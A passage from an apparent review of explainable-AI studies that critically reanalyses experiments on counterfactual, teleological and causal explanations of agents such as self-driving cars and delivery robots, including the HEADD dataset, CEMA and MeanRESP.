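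The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people who got both later predictions right:

| Explanation | Both predictions right |
|---|---|
| Experiential | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Average Q-values | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Heat map | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| None | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Experiential explanations only narrowly outperformed no explanation. Alabdulkarim and colleagues report p < 0.05 with χ² = 4.404 and three degrees of freedom, but those values correspond to p = 0.22. The counts in the table give about p = 0.04 for a direct comparison of these two groups, and about p = 0.19 for a test of any difference among the four groups. The advantage over Q-values and heat maps was not significant. Alabdulkarim and colleagues nevertheless state in the abstract that people predicted better than with "other standard types of explanation", and they repeat the claim in the abstract of a later version,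 which includes a second user study.

The experiential explanation also named the dangerous shape, an advantage that has little to do with counterfactuals. A participant who reads that the blue obstacles are dangerous can predict the next episode without thinking about the path the agent didn't take. No group received the sentence "The agent avoids blue obstacles", which might have worked just as well.

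In this study, unlike in the Pacman and motorway studies, the type of explanation associated with the best predictions also received the best ratings. Participants rated experiential explanations as easier to understand (4.38 out of 5) than Q-values (3.28) or heat maps (3.00). In written comments, 81% of those who read experiential explanations described them as useful, against 48% for Q-values and 32% for heat maps. The experiential explanations were short sentences about visible objects, whereas participants in the other two studies had to interpret blurry frames or combine videos with bar charts. People's ratings may depend more on how easy an explanation is to understand than on whether it is counterfactual. However, Gyevnar and colleagues found lower ratings for counterfactual accounts of driving even when people read them as plain text.

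### From single decisions to sequences

Research on systems that make one decision at a time is one reason people hope counterfactual explanations will help. Suppose an app judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive. It could give a cause ("because you had four glasses, you are over the limit") or a counterfactual ("if you had had two glasses, you would have been under the limit"). The counterfactual seems more helpful because it also indicates where the decision changes.

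The experiments in *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI* compared counterfactuals with causes. Participants judged counterfactuals more helpful both when they predicted the AI system's decisions and when they made their own. Counterfactuals made their own decisions more accurate but did not correspondingly improve their predictions. Byrne (2024), in *How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems*, likewise reports that people's preference for counterfactuals does not fully match how accurately they predict an AI. So even for single decisions, these findings do not show that counterfactuals help people predict a system better than causes do.

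None of the four studies of sequential agents tested this comparison directly. Their control groups received no explanation, another kind of counterfactual, or numbers and charts. The closest is the comparison of COViz with reward bars for the chosen action, which explain a choice without showing an alternative. The bars did slightly better in both studies, but neither difference was significant.

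There are also reasons to expect a smaller benefit for sequential agents. In the drinking app, changing the situation directly changes the outcome, so one sentence can explain both. For a sequential agent, a sentence about how a changed situation changes the action doesn't also show how the outcome changes. In the studies of redrawn frames and reachable situations, people learned when an agent would switch actions but still couldn't choose the right agent for a task. The app's rule may also depend on only a few numbers, so two or three counterfactuals nearly determine it, whereas a Pacman frame can change in countless ways and a redrawn frame shows only one.

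The benefit for people's own decisions could carry over more easily to changed-action counterfactuals. In the collaborative StarCraft II scenario, participants chose their own actions and did much better when an explanation named the later action that the current one enabled. That explanation was not a counterfactual, but a counterfactual could give similar information by showing what the team would lose if it built something else first.

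This benefit might depend on how good the agent is. In *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI*, counterfactuals improved people's own decisions only when the AI system's decisions were correct. A person working alongside the delivery robot most needs help when the robot wrongly decides to set off with five units of charge.

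## Explaining a self-driving car by its purpose or by what influenced it

In the experiments described so far, people tried to learn from explanations that a program produced. Gyevnar and colleagues instead asked one group of people to explain what a car had done in a short animation, asked another group to rate these explanations, and looked for what the well-rated ones had in common. They conclude that people like to hear what the car was trying to achieve, whether or not a human is driving it.

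### One stop, told in four ways

In one of the animations, a car slows down before a right turn because a building blocks its view. Once it can see round the corner, it stops for pedestrians at a crossing. Gyevnar and colleagues distinguish four modes of talking about such an event:

| Mode | Pattern | The stop at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Teleological | x happened in order to bring about y | The car stopped to let the pedestrians cross safely. |
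| Mechanistic | x happened because y happened | The car stopped because pedestrians were at the crossing. |
| Counterfactual | If x had been different, y would have happened | If there had been no pedestrians, the car would have driven on. |
| Descriptive | A restatement of what was seen | The car turned right and halted before the crossing. |

A teleological explanation cites a purpose, a function or an agent's goals. The purpose doesn't have to belong to one agent. For example, traffic laws exist to prevent accidents. A mechanistic explanation cites what came before the event and assumes that the same conditions would produce it again. It doesn't have to mention the car's machinery, so the pedestrians count as a mechanistic cause. A description is not strictly an explanation, but Gyevnar and colleagues include it because people often give one when asked to explain.

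The counterfactual in the table changes the situation and mentions no purpose. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that a counterfactual can imply a purpose if it changes the action instead. For example, "the car would have hit the pedestrians if it had not stopped" implies that the car stopped to avoid hitting them.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by ascribing goals and beliefs to it and working out what an agent with those goals and beliefs would do. Children take this stance very early in their development, and there is evidence that people also take it towards machines.

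To predict what an agent will do, we need to ascribe both the right goal and the right belief to it. If we suppose that the delivery robot with the outdated map wants to deliver the parcel and believes the parcel room is five segments away, we correctly predict that it will set off with five units of charge. The manager in the earlier example ascribed the right goal to the robot but not the false belief, so he predicted a detour.

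Gyevnar and colleagues use the stance to predict which explanations people will prefer:

1. People tend to think of a complex system such as a self-driving car as an agent with goals.
2. An explanation is more effective if it fits the way the listener already thinks about the system.
3. Teleological explanations fit the intentional stance because they cite goals.
4. Counterfactuals that change the situation do not mention a goal.
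5. People should therefore prefer teleological explanations of a self-driving car to these counterfactuals.

They add that goals are robust causes. Someone who intends to drive home will still get there if the usual road is closed, by taking another. A listener therefore learns about many possible circumstances from a goal, but only about one detour from a closed road.

The rival prediction comes from research on single decisions, in which Celar and Byrne found that people were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones. Gyevnar and colleagues suspected that this preference would not extend to a system complex enough to seem like an agent.

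The argument is incomplete, because Gyevnar and colleagues also allow that mechanistic explanations might beat counterfactual ones. If both teleological and mechanistic explanations did, people might simply dislike counterfactuals for some reason unrelated to agency. Comparing teleological explanations with mechanistic ones is more informative, since only teleological explanations have to mention a goal.

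### Writing and rating the explanations

The researchers designed 14 driving scenes and animated each as a clip of 5 to 15 seconds, seen from above, with one car coloured blue. In some scenes the blue car saves time, for example by overtaking a slow car that is probably looking for a parking space. In others it drives carefully, for example by braking sharply when a ball rolls into the road, before a child emerges from behind a truck.

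In the first study, 54 online participants each watched seven scenes. The researchers told them where the blue car was going and gave them four prompts, which they could answer in any order:

- *Descriptive:* describe the car's actions.
- *Teleological:* explain why the car chose these actions rather than others to reach its goal.
- *Mechanistic:* explain how the scenario influenced the car to act this way.
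- *Counterfactual:* describe how the scenario could change so that the car would act differently.

For half of the writers, the instructions referred to a "self-driving car". For the other half, they referred only to a "car".

The researchers removed unusable answers such as "I don't know". This left about 361 descriptions, 350 teleological answers, 339 mechanistic ones and 297 counterfactual ones, based on their averages per scene. There were fewer counterfactual answers because some writers couldn't think of a change that would alter the car's behaviour, especially when it slowed for a sharp bend or braked to merge behind a truck.

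In the second study, 382 other people rated the 986 explanations that were not descriptions. Each person watched one scene and rated 13 explanations of it. The researchers did not tell them the car's destination, which they had told the writers. For each explanation, they first rated how much it was about the car's goals, desires or intentions, about the actions of other road users, and about the road layout or traffic laws. They also counted the causes it mentioned.

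They then rated on a five-point scale whether the explanation had sufficient detail, was satisfying, seemed complete, and let them judge when to trust the car and when not to. These statements closely resemble items from Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale. The first three ratings correlated so strongly (all above 0.8) that Gyevnar and colleagues averaged them into a single measure they call quality. The researchers published the material as the Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions (HEADD) dataset.

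The paper reports 5,222 sets of ratings, but 382 people rating 13 explanations each would produce only 4,966. It also reports removing the data of 26 people who failed attention checks. An earlier version, which Gyevnar and colleagues released in March 2024, reports 356 raters and 4,963 sets of ratings, but its measures of statistical fit are identical. These measures depend on the number of ratings, so both versions probably report the same analysis of the same data. A 5% difference in the number of ratings would hardly affect the conclusions.

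### Purpose and mechanism came out level

The table shows how much higher people rated teleological and mechanistic explanations than counterfactual ones, with 95% intervals. The estimates come from a mixed model, a regression that accounts for some raters being more generous, and some explanations or scenes getting higher ratings, than others.

| Outcome | Mechanistic against counterfactual | Teleological against counterfactual |
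|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.14) | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) |
| Judging when to trust the car | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.09) |

Both kinds of explanation clearly scored higher than counterfactuals on quality, but the difference was small. Depending on how the coefficients were scaled, a coefficient of 0.1 could mean a tenth of a point on the five-point scale, or between about a tenth and a fifth of a standard deviation.

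The mechanistic prompt did at least as well as the teleological one, so the comparison of prompts doesn't support the claim in Gyevnar and colleagues' discussion that people most prefer teleological explanations. The comparison that would best test the role of the intentional stance was a tie.

The stance can reasonably be defended here, because the prompts did not produce pure examples of each mode. Raters found at least two modes in 73% of the 986 explanations. One writer, for example, said that the car saw the crossing and slowed down (a mechanistic cause) and that it stopped for the pedestrians to cross (a purpose). Explanations written for the teleological prompt did contain more about goals (p < 0.001), but if many mechanistic explanations also mentioned goals, the comparison could have hidden a real preference for purpose. Gyevnar and colleagues reply that people naturally combine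 modes, and that a cleaner separation would have made the explanations less realistic. That is true, but the mixing still means that the experiment allows only a rough comparison of purpose with mechanism.

Gyevnar and colleagues describe the higher-rated explanations as slightly more trustworthy, but the study did not measure how much people trusted the car. Raters only said how much they agreed that an explanation let them judge when to trust the car and when not to. Someone could strongly agree because an explanation had shown them that the car was dangerous.

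It is also uncertain whether the result holds equally in all 14 scenes. Allowing the effect of the prompt to vary between scenes did not improve the model's fit, but Gyevnar and colleagues warned in the March 2024 version that the study might be too small to detect such variation. The later paper reports the same figures and calls the pattern relatively robust across scenes. The earlier wording is safer, because the fit could also fail to improve if the data were too noisy to show how the scenes differ.

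### A prompt that did not ask why

The low ratings for counterfactuals may be due to the prompt the writers answered. For the teleological and mechanistic prompts, writers explained the car's actions. For the counterfactual prompt, they described changes to the scenario and were told that the car's new actions need not be the best ones. Raters then judged each answer as an "explanation of why the self-driving car behaved as it did", so even an excellent answer to the counterfactual prompt could get a low rating.

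Suppose a writer answered the prompt with "If a police officer had waved the car through, it would have kept going." This answer follows the prompt, because it describes a change that would plausibly alter the car's behaviour. But it doesn't explain why the car stopped, since no officer was there and the answer leaves out the pedestrians. Lipton's difference condition excludes such answers from contrastive explanations, but the prompt did not.

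The published examples from the crossing scene suggest that it matters whether a counterfactual changes the scenario or the car's action. One answer said that the car could have sped up if there had been no pedestrians. It changes the scenario and identifies the reason for the stop, and it averaged 4.33 out of 5. Another answer, "The car could have just kept going maybe hitting the people walking", changes the car's action. It implies a purpose but averaged only 2.13. Three selected examples for each prompt can't establish a pattern, but they show that counterfactuals ranged from good explanations to remarks that barely explained anything.

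Gyevnar and colleagues do not address this objection directly. They chose the wording to obtain counterfactuals that change the situation and are hard to read as statements of purpose. They do consider whether writers made less effort with counterfactuals. Counterfactual answers were the longest, at 24.6 words on average, and their ratings were still lower when the researchers controlled for length and grammatical complexity. This largely rules out low effort, but not the possibility that writers gave long, careful answers to a different question. Extra words also raised the ratings of counterfactuals less than those of the other two kinds, as we would expect if some of the words described changes that had little to do with the reason for the car's behaviour.

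In a better test, writers would explain why the car stopped by naming what would have had to be different for it to drive on. If those answers still received lower ratings, the counterfactual form itself would be a more likely reason for the low ratings. For now, the result is compatible with Celar and Byrne's. The counterfactuals in their drink-driving task, for example, identified the reason for the decision by stating how much alcohol would have left a person under the limit.

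### Does mentioning a goal improve an explanation?

Across all three prompts, people also gave higher quality ratings to explanations they judged to be more about the car's goals, desires or intentions. To find out which kind of content mattered most, Gyevnar and colleagues removed one kind at a time from their statistical model and measured the fit with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is lower when the fit is better and penalises complicated models.

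| Content removed from the model | AIC for quality | AIC for judging trust |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, desires or intentions | 14262 | 14712 |
| Road layout or traffic laws | 14139 | 14633 |
| Actions of other road users | 14108 | 14577 |

Removing the ratings of goal content worsened the fit most, so goal content was the best single predictor. The paper plots the coefficients but does not give their values. The association did not differ detectably between the prompts (p = 0.62 for quality), and goal content predicted quality even when the model controlled for which prompt the writer had answered.

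However, the comparison favours purpose, because the researchers divided mechanism into two scales, one for the road and one for other road users, and removing one leaves the other in the model. To compare purpose with mechanism as a whole, they would have to remove both at once. The raw correlations are also less one-sided. Goal content correlated at 0.31 with each of the three quality ratings, and content about the road or traffic laws at 0.30 to 0.32. Purpose is the stronger predictor only in the model, though the model has the advantage of accounting for people who rate everything highly.

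We also can't conclude that adding a goal to an explanation would raise its ratings. The same person judged both the goal content and the quality, and someone who likes an explanation may score it higher on every question. The order of the questions may have strengthened the link, since raters considered the car's goals just before they rated quality. The model also didn't account for length, although longer explanations received higher ratings and have more room for a goal. An experiment could avoid these problems by giving two groups the same text, with and without a statement of the car's purpose.

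Unlike the writers, the raters did not know where the car was going, which may also have affected their ratings. A statement of purpose could give them a fact they lacked, as in "This was the logical way to stay on the main road." This is a legitimate benefit, but a passenger who has chosen the destination would gain less from it.

### Who did people think was driving?

Gyevnar and colleagues also tested whether people are less willing to accept talk of goals when the agent is a machine. They compared explanations by people who had read about a "self-driving car" with those by people who had read about a "car". Ratings of the explanations did not differ significantly in quality (p = 0.44) or in how much the explanations were about goals (p = 0.40). The link between goal content and quality was also similar for both groups (p = 0.94).

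The researchers conclude from this that purpose has the same effect whether or not participants think the car is autonomous. But only the writers received different information about the car. The questions in the second study referred to "the self-driving car" for all raters, so they had good reason to think that no human was driving, even when they read an explanation by someone who had been told only about a "car".

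The comparison therefore tests whether the label changed what people wrote, not whether raters would judge the same explanation differently if they thought a person was driving. To test the latter, the researchers would have to vary what they told the raters. *Human Interpretation of Goal-Directed Autonomous Car Behavior* comes closer to this design, because its participants saw images of cars with or without a driver and rated how intentional the cars' behaviour was.

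The writers' label was also weaker than the phrase "human driver" suggests, because the comparison group's instructions did not mention a human. People watching an animation for a study of driving decisions may not have thought about whether the car had a driver, although most people would assume that an ordinary car has one.

A non-significant difference doesn't by itself show that two groups are alike, so Gyevnar and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the data. For both quality and goal content, the factor was 0.02, or about 50 to 1 in favour of a model that ignores the label. This probably overstates the evidence. A common approximation gives 0.02 for a p-value of 0.44 if we treat the roughly 5,000 sets of ratings as independent. But the label varied only between writers, and there were 54 of them. With 54 in place of 5,000, the same formula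 gives about 0.18, or between 5 and 6 to 1, which still favours no difference but much less strongly.

When the prompt asked only for a description, 138 of 361 answers (38%) contained phrases that the researchers took as signs of purpose. They see this as a natural tendency to take the intentional stance. However, the percentage depends on a broad list of phrases. The most common, "wait to", can describe a stationary car without ascribing much purpose to it, and "have to" may express a constraint rather than a goal. The writers had also just learned the car's destination, and they could answer the prompt about its goal before the one asking for a description.

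Even so, people wrote about a self-driving car's goals without apparent difficulty, and raters who read about one did not seem to object. This is good evidence that people will describe such a car in terms of purpose. Gyevnar and colleagues add that people may find this language convenient without believing that the car has a mind.

### Explanations without access to the car's reasons

Neither the writers nor the raters had a record of how the blue car chose its actions in a particular clip, although some writers had read a general account of how it works. The writers inferred its reasons from a clip, and the raters judged those inferences after watching the same clip. An explanation could therefore be rated highly for being plausible even if a real car would have behaved this way for a different reason. For example, a car might slow down before a blocked view because its program predicts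 that someone could be there, or because its training happened to reward low speeds near buildings. "It slowed down in case someone was crossing" would sound equally plausible in either case.

Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that their participants explained the behaviour they observed, not the logic of a particular AI model. They reply that the calculations inside a modern neural network are arguably impossible to explain in their own terms, and that building better explanations requires knowing how people explain things. Both points justify collecting the data, but they don't show that a program should give the explanation people like best, since that explanation might not be true of the car.

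Gyevnar and colleagues also say it is unclear whether people would still prefer these explanations if they knew more about the AI model. Their original design could have provided some evidence, because the March 2024 version of the paper reports that they gave half of the writers who read about a self-driving car the general account of how the car works. Neither version reports what difference this made.

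In *What did my car say?* (2025), 232 people took part in a simulated driving study in which some of the car's explanations contained errors. The errors made people less satisfied with the explanations and less comfortable relying on the car. People also rated the car's driving ability lower, although the driving was identical. They may not react this way to a plausible but false statement of purpose, because they see nothing on the road that contradicts it.

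Gyevnar and colleagues also warn that, after an accident, a company could describe its car as if it were a person who had wanted to avoid the pedestrian, and so draw attention away from the people who designed it. Designers could mislead users unintentionally, too, by encouraging them to think of the car as more human than it is. Both risks are more serious because people easily accept explanations that refer to a car's purpose.

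The study's most important gap is that it measured only how good the explanations seemed and did not test whether they helped people understand the car. The intentional stance is a method of prediction, so the natural test of an explanation that relies on it is whether people can then predict what the car will do. Gyevnar and colleagues say it is still an open question whether teleological explanations help people predict an autonomous vehicle's behavior.

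The answer may depend on what people have to predict. Someone who knows that the car is heading for an exit can expect it to take another route there if traffic blocks the first one. To predict whether it will brake for a pedestrian who is still ten metres from the crossing, they need to know the mechanism that triggers braking. A program with access to the car's decision process could explain both purpose and mechanism, as CEMA, a system from the same research group, does.

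## Preference for and trust in computed causal explanations

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes CEMA (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems), which takes its explanations from the program that plans a simulated car's driving. The paper also reports a survey in which 200 people rated these explanations and answered questions about trust. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) presents a different method and two studies with about 200 people each. None of these studies tested whether people could predict what the agent would do, so they provide evidence about preference and trust but not understanding.

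### Rewinding and replaying the traffic

Unlike the explanations in the StarCraft II studies, CEMA's don't require anyone to draw a causal graph. They require a simulator that can play the traffic forward in many different ways. Designers also have to list the features that an explanation may mention, such as whether a vehicle brakes, turns or drives more slowly than the car. To explain a lane change, CEMA works as follows:

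1. It rewinds the recorded traffic to a moment before the lane change.
2. From there it simulates 100 possible futures, in which the other vehicles and the car may act differently.
3. It looks for what distinguishes the futures in which the car changes lanes from those in which it doesn't.

The procedure follows Quillien and Lucas's psychological theory that people imagine alternatives similar to what happened and pick as causes the events that vary most closely with the outcome.

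To find the car's purpose, CEMA compares the average of each kind of reward, such as travel time or avoiding collisions, between the two groups of futures. To find mechanistic causes, it fits a logistic regression that uses the vehicles' behaviour to predict whether the car will change lanes, then ranks the features by their weights. It runs separate simulations for the regression, rewinding further, to the start of the car's previous action, so that earlier events can vary too.

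This invented example uses one set of 100 simulations for simplicity. A van pulls in front of the car, and the car then changes lanes.

| Van | Car | Futures | Average time to destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Changes lanes | 54 | 20 s |
| Brakes | Stays behind | 6 | 30 s |
| Keeps its speed | Changes lanes | 6 | 20 s |
| Keeps its speed | Stays behind | 34 | 20 s |

The car changes lanes in 90% of the futures in which the van brakes and in 15% of the others. If a motorcycle further back speeds up in 50 of the 100 futures, and the car changes lanes in 30 of those and in 30 of the other 50, the van's braking would get a large weight and the motorcycle's acceleration almost none. The mechanistic answer is therefore that the van was slowing down.

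To find the purpose of the lane change, the program compares the average time with it, 20 seconds, to the average time without it, 21.5 seconds. If no other reward differs by more, the program gives saving time as the purpose.

Gyevnar and colleagues liken this comparison to a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, but here the car changes lanes mostly because the van brakes. When the van brakes, changing lanes saves 10 seconds, but the comparison shows a saving of only 1.5 seconds because the van kept moving in most of the futures without a lane change. If staying behind a moving van took only 17 seconds, the average without a lane change would be 18.95 seconds, and the comparison would wrongly show that changing lanes takes longer. When CEMA looks for an action's purpose, it rewinds only to just before the action, which probably limits this problem because the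 traffic has less time to vary.

CEMA's ranking of purposes also depends on the units used. CEMA orders the differences by size, and the published results for a similar lane change give them in seconds, radians per second and other units. If time were measured in minutes, the number for time saved would be 60 times smaller and might no longer rank first.

Some of the mechanistic causes could be effects of the action they are meant to explain. In the published scene, CEMA's main reason for the lane change is that the other vehicle will be "slower than us". But the car accelerates after changing lanes, so the lane change would be part of why the other vehicle is slower. CEMA's explanation also includes the other vehicle's braking, which is less likely to be an effect of the lane change.

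Gyevnar and colleagues compared CEMA's explanations in four scenes with those of the experts who had built the planner, and the two sets agreed. The main causes CEMA identified stayed the same when they increased the traffic in the lane-change scene to 20 vehicles, and even when they used far fewer than 100 simulations. These results are encouraging, but agreement with experts in four scenes is a weaker test than changing a supposed cause in many scenes and checking whether the car acts differently.

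### CEMA's explanations against human ones

For each of the four scenes, Gyevnar and colleagues mixed five CEMA explanations with 25 highly rated human explanations from the HEADD dataset. Each participant watched two scenes and rated how well ten explanations of each scene explained the car's actions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the participants saw CEMA's explanations in bold and learned that the car had generated them. The other half saw no labels.

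The survey also measured trust, with nine statements adapted from the scale by Hoffman and colleagues. About half the participants answered them before reading any explanations and the rest afterwards. The table gives the published coefficients, standard errors and p-values, and the p-values that the coefficients and standard errors imply.

| Effect | Coefficient (standard error) | Published p | Implied p |
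|---|---|---|---|
| **On ratings of explanations** | | | |
| Written by a person, with CEMA's labelled | −0.16 (0.08) | 0.21 | 0.046 |
| Written by a person, without labels | −0.22 (0.08) | < 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Experience of self-driving technology | 0.10 (0.06) | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| **On trust** | | | |
| Answering after reading | 0.11 (0.05) | < 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Higher ratings of CEMA's explanations | 0.35 (0.15) | ≈ 0 | 0.02 |
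| Higher ratings of human explanations | 0.12 (0.15) | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Experience of self-driving technology | 0.33 (0.05) | ≈ 0 | < 0.001 |
| CEMA's explanations labelled | 0.02 (0.05) | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Three of the published p-values (0.21, 0.85 and the first "≈ 0") don't match the coefficients and standard errors next to them, and rounding can't explain the differences. The 2023 preprint of *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* has the same figures in its main text, so the mismatch predates the published version. If the coefficients and standard errors are correct, people rated CEMA's explanations significantly higher even with labels.

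The size of the advantage without labels is also unclear. In the kind of model that the preprint's appendix describes, −0.22 would normally be added to −0.16, making the gap 0.38. But a number added in this way would usually have a standard error larger than 0.08, so −0.22 may be the whole gap.

On either reading, CEMA's explanations did at least as well as the human ones in this survey. It is less certain that other explanations by CEMA would do as well, because the survey used only 20. The average ratings of individual explanations varied a lot, from 1.80 to 4.11 in the lane-change scene, with a standard deviation of about half a point. With 20 explanations from CEMA and 100 from people, the choice of explanations alone would give the gap between the two groups' ratings a standard error of about 0.12, so a gap of 0.22 could be due to chance. The statistical model accounted for differences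 between scenes but not between individual explanations.

The human writers also lacked access to the car's own planner, which CEMA could use. The survey therefore doesn't show that a program explains better than a person with the same information.

### A small rise in trust

People who answered the trust questions after reading gave slightly higher ratings on average. Agreement that self-driving cars are predictable rose most, from 3.10 to 3.33 out of 5. Agreement that they are reliable and correct at all times hardly changed (2.30 and 2.32), and neither did wariness (3.88 and 3.84). Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that trust remained low and suggest that people may prefer cars to drive more cautiously than those in the study did.

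The rise in trust can't be credited to CEMA alone, because every participant read a mix of its explanations and human ones. Testing whether either source raised trust would require a separate group for each. The participants who answered after reading the explanations had also watched two clips of a car driving without an accident. If the others answered before seeing any clips, the driving itself could have raised trust.

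The rise may also be due to chance. The model in the preprint's appendix allows for differences between the nine trust questions but not between people, so it treats 1,800 answers from 200 people as independent. By the earlier formula for correlated answers, a correlation of 0.04 between one person's answers would be enough to make the rise non-significant. Answers to questions about the same attitude are usually much more strongly correlated.

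Gyevnar and colleagues also report that people who rated CEMA's explanations higher trusted self-driving cars more, while ratings of human explanations had little relation to trust. They suggest that CEMA may be better at improving trust. But half of these people answered the trust questions before reading any explanations, so the explanations can't have caused their trust. People who already trusted self-driving cars may simply have given higher ratings to explanations written from the car's point of view. The coefficients for CEMA's explanations (0.35) and human explanations (0.12) are also only about one standard error apart, which is too little to show that their relations to trust differ.

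### A causal model of the agent's calculation

Nashed and colleagues explain agents that choose actions by solving a Markov decision process. This is a description of a decision problem that lists the possible states and actions, the reward R(s, a, s′) for each step, and the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a leads from state s to state s′. The agent calculates the value of each state by the equation

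V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where the sum runs over all possible next states and γ makes later rewards count for less. The agent then takes the action that gives the highest sum.

The method turns this calculation into a structural causal model whose variables are the rewards, probabilities and values, and whose outcome is the chosen action. A program can change a reward, solve the equation again and check whether the agent would have acted differently. Unlike the action influence model, which described the game, this model describes the computation behind the decision. Its explanations can therefore be faithful, provided that the agent chooses by solving this equation.

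The same framework gives four kinds of explanation, which cite features of the current state, rewards, the probabilities of an action's outcomes, or future states. For the first kind, the program keeps the policy fixed and changes the state instead.

The MeanRESP algorithm scores how responsible each variable is for the action. Suppose the delivery robot's charge can be any whole number of units from one to nine. The robot has four units and turns towards the charger, but with five or more it would go straight on. Five of the nine possible values would change the action, so the charge gets a score of 5/9, or about 0.56.

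Now suppose that the robot also turns whenever a battery warning light is on, and that the light is on. Changing the charge alone no longer changes the action, and neither does switching off the light. The robot goes straight on only if both change. Both are still causes, but they share the responsibility. If k other variables have to change along with a cause, its responsibility is 1/(1 + k), which is ½ here. MeanRESP combines this with the share of changes that would work. For the charge, five of nine values work, and only with one of the light's two settings, so the score is

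5/9 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/36 ≈ 0.14.

The light gets the same score.

These scores depend on which alternatives the researcher allows. If the battery could hold up to 19 units, the charge in the simpler case would score 15/19, or 0.79, even though the robot's rule and situation would be the same.

MeanRESP can reveal that designers have chosen the wrong rewards. In one of the paper's examples, a robot gets a reward each time it is repaired, and it keeps returning for repairs instead of finishing its task. MeanRESP shows that the reward for one of the goals has no influence on the robot's decision, because the robot will never visit that goal.

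Checking every combination of changes takes too long for large problems, so Nashed and colleagues also offer a version of their method that checks only a sample. It can miss a cause, but any cause it reports meets their definition. For explanations that cite future states, they instead search for the states that contribute most to the current value and rank them by that contribution. They describe this search as a heuristic, and it doesn't include a formal causal test.

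### Ranking seven explanations

In the first of their two studies, Nashed and colleagues compared their explanations with those from earlier methods. About 200 online participants watched three clips of a simulated car on a motorway. For each clip, they ranked seven explanations by how much they thought each would help someone understand the car.

Four explanations came from the new framework, one of each kind. The other three came from heuristic methods by Elizalde and colleagues (features of the situation), Khan and colleagues (rewards) and Wang and colleagues (probabilities). All seven used the same sentence pattern, with the word "because", so participants could not tell from the wording which ones came from a causal analysis.

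People preferred the new framework's explanation to the heuristic one for each of the three kinds of information that both approaches covered. Nashed and colleagues compared all 21 pairs of methods with Mann–Whitney tests, corrected for the number of comparisons, and report p-values below 0.0001 for the resulting order. However, the Mann–Whitney test is meant for separate groups, and here the same people ranked every explanation three times, so a test for paired rankings would have been more suitable. Differences this clear would probably still be significant under such a test, but we can't confirm that from the published p-values.

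Preferences also depended on what an explanation cited. Explanations that cited the situation were the most popular, and people preferred them to those that cited rewards or probabilities. Elizalde's heuristic explanations that cited the situation ranked at least as high as the new framework's explanations that cited rewards or probabilities. Explanations that cited future states came second overall, although they rely on a heuristic too. The results therefore do not show that people prefer every causal explanation to every heuristic one.

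Nashed and colleagues compared the kinds of explanation in a way that put future states at a disadvantage. Only one of the seven explanations used future states, while every other kind had two, and they counted only the better-ranked of the two. If people had ranked the explanations at random, future states would have beaten each other kind in only a third of rankings.

People may have preferred the new explanations because they were more complete. In the paper's example, the heuristic explanation for a move to the right is only that the car was in the left lane. The new framework adds that the car was two seconds from a collision in that lane and that the right lane was empty. The heuristic explanation fails Lipton's difference condition, since the car would also have been in the left lane if it had stayed there. The longer explanation is better, but the study can't show whether people would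 still prefer the new framework if the heuristic explanations gave as many relevant facts.

### Passengers and drivers

The second study, also with about 200 people, tested whether preferences depend on how much control a person has over the car. Nashed and colleagues told one group that they were passengers who could not intervene, and the other that they were drivers who could press a key at any time to signal that they wanted to take over. Everyone watched several clips, each with one explanation from the new framework. They then rated on a five-point scale how necessary the explanation was and how it affected their trust and understanding.

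The two groups' ratings differed significantly only for explanations that cite future states (p = 0.005, against a corrected threshold of 0.0125). The p-value for explanations that cite rewards was 0.06. Nashed and colleagues used Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which compare the whole distribution of ratings, so a significant result doesn't mean that one group gave higher ratings on average.

The evidence for this difference is weak, so the study leaves open whether drivers and passengers want different explanations. Each test combined the ratings of trust, understanding and necessity, which correlated at 0.53 to 0.67 for explanations of future states. Allowing for this correlation among the three answers about each clip raises the p-value to roughly 0.14. This estimate may be too high because the test is conservative with five-point ratings, or too low because it ignores that each person rated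 several clips.

On average across all the explanations, ratings of trust and understanding were correlated (r = 0.68), and the most common answer was "somewhat agree". Nashed and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations improved both. The study shows that participants believed the explanations had helped, but it can't compare their trust with that of people who received no explanations, because every participant received them. The StarCraft II study made that comparison and found that causal explanations had no significant effect on trust.

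### More trust and well-placed trust

People can prefer an explanation without trusting the agent more. Even when an explanation increases their trust, that trust is well placed only if they rely on the agent when it is right and step in when it is wrong.

Suppose that the delivery robot sets off on 100 trips, and that on 20 of them it has too little charge to arrive. A supervisor can let it go or stop it. These invented figures show what she might do with two different explanations:

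| | Lets it go on the 80 sound trips | Lets it go on the 20 failing trips |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 12 |
| "The robot always plans for its battery" | 72 | 18 |
| "The robot charges only below five units" | 76 | 4 |

The vague assurance raises her reliance most, from 60 trips to 90, but she is just as willing to let the robot go when it will fail as when it will succeed. Stating the threshold raises her reliance less, to 80 trips, and she stops most of the trips that would fail. The assurance could still score higher on a trust questionnaire. Even her count of correct decisions would rise from 56 to 74 with the assurance, because most trips would succeed anyway, but stranded robots would also increase from 12 to 18.

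The CEMA survey tested whether people preferred CEMA's explanations to human ones, and whether they trusted self-driving cars more after reading a mixture of both. The ranking study tested only preference. The study of passengers and drivers asked whether explanations had increased their trust, and compared the two groups' answers. None of these studies tested whether trust was well placed. That would have required including cases where the agent was wrong and recording what people did in response.

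Nashed and colleagues discuss this gap, distinguishing trust, a belief, from reliance, a behaviour that researchers can sometimes observe directly. They argue that reliance may be the better thing to study in machines. Participants in their driver group already had a key for taking over. If some clips had shown a car about to make a mistake, researchers could have measured whether explanations led people to press the key only in those clips.

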